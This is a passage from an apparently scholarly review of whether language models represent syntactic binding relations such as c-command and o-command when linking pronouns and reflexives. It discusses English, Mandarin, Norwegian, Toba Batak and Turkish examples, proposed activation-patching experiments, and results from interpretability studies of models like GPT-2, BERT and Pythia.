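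A shared label therefore records that two mentions corefer, but not which one licenses the other. A model could assign the same two labels in "Anna recognized herself" and the ungrammatical "Herself recognized Anna". To tell the sentences apart, it has to use other information when it assigns the labels. Afterward, it can answer "Whom did Anna recognize?" from the labels alone.

A pointer's direction is the direction of retrieval, from a later word back to an earlier one. In "When the boy finished his essay, he was happy", a pointer can run from "he" back to "the boy". In "When he finished his essay, the boy was happy", causal masking allows a pointer only from "the boy" back to "he". The antecedent is "the boy" in both sentences, so we can tell from a pointer's direction which word came first, but not which word depends on the other.

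Some kinds of reference need more than one label per mention. Branco discusses "John told Mary that Kim talked about them", where "them" can mean John and Mary together, and writes the index of "them" as the sum of the indices of "John" and "Mary". "Them" overlaps with both names, which do not overlap with each other. A model would need to give "them" a set of labels, or a new label with a record of its members.

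Bound variables are harder still, because "Every boy thinks he won" mentions no particular boy whose label "he" could share. In "Alfred thinks he is a great cook, and Felix does too", a shared label for "Alfred" and "he" yields only the reading in which both men think Alfred is a great cook. For the reading in which each man thinks he himself is a great cook, the model also has to store that "he" depends on whoever is doing the thinking. The pronoun depends on the subject and not the reverse, but a model could store this as "same as the subject of 'thinks'" without keeping the whole syntax tree.

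### The dispute over c-command

The case for using the tree to form links rests on examples that word order cannot explain. Besides their four sentences about the boy and his essay, Coopmans and Martin give a pair of questions:

- "Who said he finished his essay?"
- "Who did he say finished his essay?"

Only the first question can mean "which person claimed to have finished his own essay?", although "who" comes before "he" in both. This is because readers understand "who" in the second question as the subject of "finished", a position that "he" c-commands, so Principle C applies, as it does to the last sentence about the boy. Children respect the principle in both kinds of sentence from about age three.

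Coopmans and Martin's doubts about next-word prediction also apply here. Even if the principle improved a model's predictions, word order might improve them almost as much. Or the principle might help with sentences about the boy but not with questions, and the model would then fail to capture what the two have in common.

Their own evidence from a model is a conversation with GPT-4o in November 2024. The model correctly answered that "he" and "the boy" were different people in "He was happy when the boy finished his essay", then wrongly added that a suitable context could make them the same person. One conversation with a model from 2024 is weak evidence about current systems. The conversation also tests whether the model can describe what a sentence could mean, which is a different skill from interpreting the sentence in a text.

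The two questions rule out a simple word-order rule, but they do not favor c-command over grammatical role. "Who" is the subject of the higher clause in the first question. In the second, "he" is the subject of the higher clause and "who" belongs to the lower one. A rule that ranks the higher clause's subject above everything in the lower clause would give the right answer for both.

Branco uses a relation of this kind, called o-command. It ranks the phrases that a verb selects: the subject comes first, then the direct object, then the indirect object and so on. A phrase o-commands the phrases below it in this ranking and everything inside them. Branco's main argument for o-command comes from two sentences:

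- "Peter didn't talk to John about himself."
- "About himself, Peter didn't talk to John."

"Himself" can refer to either man in both sentences. But in the first sentence "John" is inside the phrase "to John" and so does not c-command "himself", and in the second neither man c-commands the fronted phrase. Fronting the phrase does not change the ranking of grammatical roles, so o-command correctly predicts that it makes no difference. A defender of c-command could apply the condition to the position of "about himself" before fronting, much as Coopmans and Martin do with "who", but this would not explain how "John" can be the antecedent in the first sentence.

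The ranking also varies between languages. In Norwegian, "Lars fortalte Jon om seg selv" ("Lars told Jon about himself") can only mean that Lars talked about Lars. Branco accounts for this by ranking the Norwegian subject above all other roles and leaving the others unranked. A rule that simply picks the subject has trouble with Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Its verbs have an active and an "objective" form, and in the latter the reflexive can be the subject while its antecedent is the object. According to Branco, the ranking from the active sentence applies to both forms.

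Benjamin Bruening argued in 2014 that the condition should bring back word order, combined with a command relation that counts only larger units such as clauses and noun phrases. Chris Barker argued in 2012 that a quantified phrase can bind a pronoun without c-commanding it. In "Every boy's mother loves him", "him" can stand for each boy in turn, although "every boy" is inside the subject and so doesn't c-command "him". Such sentences are a problem for Grodzinsky and Reinhart's conclusion that bound variables, at least, require c-command.

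Frank and Vijay-Shanker, by contrast, make c-command the basis of the tree itself. Linguists usually define trees by containment and precedence, but these make it easy to define other relations that grammars never seem to use, such as "p-command", which holds when some phrase containing the first element comes before the second. Frank and Vijay-Shanker instead derive containment from c-command, so that x contains y if everything that c-commands x also c-commands y. In the small tree above, only B c-commands C, and B also c-commands D and E, so C contains D and E.

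If a probe recovers that whole tree from a model's activations, containment and c-command each determine the other, so the probe cannot show which of the two the model uses, or whether it uses either to interpret pronouns.

### Sentences that separate the accounts

The table compares simple versions of three rules, leaving out gender. Unless noted otherwise, it applies c-command to the words where they appear in the sentence. It also treats the first object of "showed" as c-commanding the second, which is a common analysis.

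| Sentence | Usual English reading | C-command | Order or nearness | Subject role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother of the queen hurt himself | The brother | The brother | First noun: the brother. Nearest noun: the queen | The brother |
| The nurse showed the king himself in the mirror | The king | The nurse or the king | First noun: the nurse. Nearest noun: the king | The nurse |
| Near him, Dan saw a snake | "Him" can be Dan | Possible | Impossible if the antecedent must come first | Possible |
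| Near Dan, he saw a snake | "He" is not Dan | Impossible, if "near Dan" counts as following "snake" | Possible | Impossible |
| Every boy's mother loves him | "Him" can vary with the boys | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

No rule is right in every row. Subject role fails on the sentence about the king in the mirror, word order fails on the snake sentences, and surface c-command fails on the boys' mothers. The mirror sentence is the most useful for testing language models because its antecedent is an object, so it can separate subject role from c-command, which the reflexive experiments on GPT-2 and BERT could not do.

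The original sentence needs a small change, since the king is also the nearest noun and the only one that is clearly male. Two versions together avoid this problem:

- "The queen showed the brother of the king himself in the mirror."
- "The queen showed the king's brother himself in the mirror."

The brother is the antecedent of "himself" in both versions. A model that picks the nearest noun would choose the king in the first version, and a model that picks the first male noun would choose the king in the second. A model that picks only the subject would choose the queen, who does not match "himself" in gender. To succeed on both versions, a model would therefore need something closer to c-command or o-command.

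### A patching experiment

Such sentences can also show how a model holds the link once it has formed it. The base text would give each person a hometown:

"The queen is from Rome, the king is from Cairo and the king's brother is from Oslo. The queen showed the king's brother himself in the mirror. The person in the mirror is from"

The right answer is Oslo. The source text would have different people and a subject as the antecedent:

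"The duke is from Paris, the duke's uncle is from Lima and the duchess is from Delhi. The duke's uncle showed the duchess himself in the mirror. The person in the mirror is from"

Here the right answer is Lima. Researchers would take the activations from "himself" to "mirror" in the source text and insert them at the same words in the base text. The answer would depend on what those activations carry:

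| What the activations carry | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| "The second person mentioned" | Cairo |
| "The subject" | Rome |
| The hometown itself | Lima |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Oslo |

The answer "Cairo" would favor an ordering ID, and "Rome" would favor a label for grammatical role. The word "himself" makes the queen an unlikely answer, so researchers would need to test a second version with other genders before rejecting the role label. No answer in the table would favor c-command, because c-command is a relation between two positions and the activations would already contain the result of any comparison between them.

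Researchers would have to intervene earlier to find out whether c-command helps to form the link. They could identify the attention heads that a model needs for reflexives with subject antecedents, as in "The brother of the queen hurt himself", then disable those heads in the two mirror sentences about the king's brother. If the model still predicted "himself", the heads probably detect subjects. If it failed there too, the heads probably serve a broader relation, such as c-command or o-command.

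The sentence "The queen talked to the king about himself" could separate o-command from strict c-command, because "the king" o-commands "himself" but does not strictly c-command it. A mechanism that computes strict c-command should contribute nothing to linking these two. Researchers would also need a control such as "The king arrived. He was tired", where neither relation holds between "the king" and "he". If disabling the attention heads being tested also disrupted that link, the heads might only match gender and number.

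### Reflexives with distant antecedents

Some languages have reflexives that can refer outside their own clause, which gives a model a choice that English usually excludes. In Mandarin, "Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*" can mean that Mary trusted herself or that she trusted Jack. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Yang, 2025) tested 21 models on sentences in which another factor determines the antecedent.

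*Ziji* has the same form for men and women, so the word itself does not show which person a model links it to. Yang therefore placed each sentence in a frame such as "If Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*, then Mary trusted herself" and compared it with a version that ended "then Mary trusted him". Yang took the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are under the model on average, as the preferred reading. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do not provide the necessary probabilities, so Yang asked them to pick the more natural sentence.

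The main test had 240 sentences, most generated from templates. Twenty-four native speakers judged the sentences, with three judging each one. The first five rows of the table show the percentage of correct choices, and the last row shows how often the nearer antecedent was chosen when either was acceptable.

| Test | People | BERT (Chinese) | Mengzi-BERT | GPT-2 XLarge (Chinese) | CPM-Generate | GPT-4o |
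|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" in the lower clause blocks the distant reading | 92.5 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 27.5 |
| The antecedent must be animate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The verb requires the near reading ("reflect on") | 100.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
| The verb requires the distant reading ("flatter") | 97.5 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 97.5 |
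| The antecedent must be a subject | 87.5 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Ambiguous sentences: near antecedent chosen | 17.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The two rows about verbs show why a single score can mislead. GPT-2 XLarge was always right when the verb required the near reading and always wrong when it required the distant one, so it ignored the verb. Chinese BERT had the opposite bias, so a model that favors one end of the sentence doesn't necessarily favor the nearest noun.

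The last row is a baseline for the first. In "Jack knew that I trusted *ziji*", only the speaker can be the antecedent, but a model that always chose the nearer subject would score 100% without having learned this rule. Replacing "I" with "he" or "she" makes the sentence ambiguous. People chose the near antecedent in 92.5% of the sentences with "I" and 17.5% of the ambiguous ones. CPM-Generate's rate fell from 100% to 50%, which Yang treats as the one clear case of human-like behavior. GPT-2 XLarge's fell by 30 points, so a fixed preference for the near antecedent does not fully explain its score either. GPT-4o, unlike people, chose the near antecedent more often in the ambiguous sentences.

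These tests do not isolate c-command. Jack c-commands *ziji* whether the lower subject is "I" or "Mary", so the difference must come from that subject's grammatical person. The test that requires a subject as antecedent comes closer to isolating c-command. In "She gave him a book about *ziji*", the book is about her. "Him" also c-commands *ziji*, on the same analysis as for "showed the king himself", so c-command alone allows an antecedent that Mandarin excludes. Models averaged 50.5% on this test, about the rate for guessing, but Mengzi-BERT came within three points of the human score.

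GPT-4o averaged 68.5% on the constructed sentences but 99%, the same as people, on 240 sentences from a corpus, many of them from literature. Yang suspects that its training data included the corpus texts. The corpus test also replaced *ziji* with an explicit form such as "herself", so it measured which form fitted the passage. Both prompted models' answers changed with the order of the options. For these reasons, neither of GPT-4o's scores is a reliable measure of how well it interprets *ziji*.

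Perspective also matters, because a distant antecedent of *ziji* is often the person whose thoughts or viewpoint the text reports. Linguists call cues to this person logophoric. *Do Language Models Use Logophoric Cues?* (Dong, 2026) tested four such cues in two model families: verb type, explicit marking of perspective, discourse topic, and the relations between sentences. The models were sensitive to all four at rates above chance, but they used cues from particular words more reliably than cues from the wider discourse. A rule that used only the syntactic tree would miss these cues whenever they changed and the tree did not.

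Turkish has two reflexives of this kind, *kendi* and *kendisi*. Traditional descriptions restrict *kendi* to antecedents in its own clause, but in experiments speakers also accept more distant ones. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (Karakaş 2026) compared two models on 100 sentences like "Ali saw that Fatma watched self", half with each reflexive. Trendyol-LLM-7B, a model adapted to Turkish, favored the nearer person (here, Fatma) in 71 sentences. OpenAI's o1-mini did so in 48, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

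Ali and Fatma are both subjects that c-command the reflexive, so the experiment concerns distance between clauses. Even for that question, the method is flawed. Karakaş inferred the antecedent from whether a model preferred the continuation "Ali watched" or "Fatma watched", but Fatma does the watching on either reading, and the readings differ in whom she watched. Trendyol-LLM may have preferred "Fatma watched" only because it repeats what the sentence says. Karakaş also tested the two models differently, prompting o1-mini to choose between the continuations but using perplexity to measure Trendyol-LLM's preference.

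None of these three studies examined activations or attention heads. They show that models respond to some of the factors that govern distant antecedents, but a model could do so whether or not it represents the syntactic tree.

### Do other dependencies share a structural mechanism?

If models had a general way of computing c-command, they might use it for more than pronouns. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for shared mechanisms in two other types of dependency. The first is the filler-gap dependency, in which a word such as "who" fills a role later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "her". The second is the link between "any" and a word that permits it, such as "no".

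They patched attention heads and MLPs in Pythia and Gemma 3 models, using seven filler-gap constructions and eight constructions with "any". In Pythia-1b, the same three heads (two in layer 7 and one in layer 9) carried information about the filler to the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. For "any", the important components differed between constructions. Sentences about capital cities, with similar distances between the relevant words, produced a different pattern from the filler-gap sentences, so distance alone does not explain the shared heads.

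The shared mechanism developed faster for the more common construction. Questions like "The man knows who the teacher liked" are about 15 times as common in one English corpus as sentences like "Who the teacher liked is...". The patching scores for the common type had nearly reached their final level after 4,000 training steps, while those for the rare type were still rising at 10,000. The model eventually used the same heads for both. This suggests that a model can learn one mechanism for constructions that look different, even when some of them are rare.

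Although "any" normally needs a c-commanding word to permit it, Kumon and Yanaka's patches traced only whether a permitting word was present. They changed the first word, for example from "no" to "the", but never moved "no" to a position from which it does not c-command "any". Their results for "any" are therefore weaker evidence against a general mechanism for c-command than they seem. Kumon and Yanaka also point out that "any" depends on meaning as well as structure, and "no", "if" and "only" differ in meaning. A model could use one structural check and still need different components to recognize these words.

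Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 and tested Pythia-1b on BLiMP, the benchmark of paired sentences. Accuracy rose on most filler-gap sets that were not already near their maximum. It also rose noticeably on the binding sets and on verb agreement across a distractor. They suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure more generally. For reflexives, this evidence is promising but inconclusive, because a model can solve several of BLiMP's binding sets with the shortcuts that Kodner and colleagues identified.

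In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found less overlap for binding. They examined individual entries of the residual stream in seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they selected the 1% of entries whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these entries to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random entries. The table shows the percentage of selected entries that two sets shared.

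| Category | Sets in the same category | Sets in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Agreement between subject and verb | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Agreement between reflexive and antecedent | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Binding (Principle A) | 6.5% | 5.2% |

The sets that test whether a reflexive has the right gender or number have much more in common with each other than the sets that test Principle A do. At first sight, models seem to have a shared mechanism for agreement but not for binding.

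However, the measurements came from the last word of each sentence, after the model had processed the reflexive. The selected entries may therefore respond to the consequences of an error instead of taking part in the search for an antecedent. The errors in the Principle A sets also vary, from a name in the wrong clause to a wrong ending on a verb, so the model could search for the antecedent in the same way each time and still produce different activations at the last word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the sets involve different searches, though it is good evidence that they produce different activations.

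Models also seem to restrict the filler-gap mechanism in structures that linguists call islands. Speakers find "I know what he looked down and saw" much better than "I know what he hates art and loves", although both take "what" out of one of two verb phrases joined by "and". Transformers show similar preferences. Causal interventions suggest that both sentences engage the ordinary filler-gap mechanism and that the model blocks it more strongly in the second. Since the two sentences share this structure, the strength of the block must depend at least partly on the words, not just on the shape of the syntax tree.

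A model could also approximate c-command by following grammatical dependencies, which link each word to another word instead of grouping words into phrases. In "The brother of the queen hurt himself", both "himself" and "brother" depend on "hurt", so "brother" is two steps from "himself". "Queen" depends on "brother", so it is three steps away. In "The nurse showed the king himself", "nurse" and "king" are each two steps from "himself", and c-command allows both as antecedents.

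In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) show that some attention heads connect words more than one step apart in a sentence's dependency tree. In "He sat on the chair", "chair" depends on "sat" and "on" depends on "chair", so "sat" and "on" are two steps apart. For each type of link, they measured how often a head gave the most weight to the word at the other end. In GPT-2 XL, the best head connected pairs like "sat" and "on" 71% of the time, compared with 41% for pairs like "sat" and "chair". Many of the two-step pairs were neighboring words, which are easy to connect. When neighboring pairs were excluded, the figures were 57% and 41%.

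They then made the selected heads spread their attention evenly over the earlier words, leaving the first token's weight unchanged. Doing this to the 10% of heads that best matched the one-step link lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on BLiMP by 1.4 points, and doing it to the 10% that best matched the two-step path lowered it by 4.8 points. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the losses were 4.7 and 25.2 points. These heads matter for prediction, but such broad damage does not show that they matter because they follow syntax.

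Sashida and colleagues studied paths that run down the tree, from a verb to a noun and on to a preposition, but the path from "himself" to "brother" goes up to the verb and down again. Their measure also ignores which word depends on the other, so it could not detect the asymmetry that distinguishes c-command from a symmetric link. The same method could test the up-and-down path in the mirror sentences, where the antecedent is an object and a head that attends only to subjects would select the queen instead.
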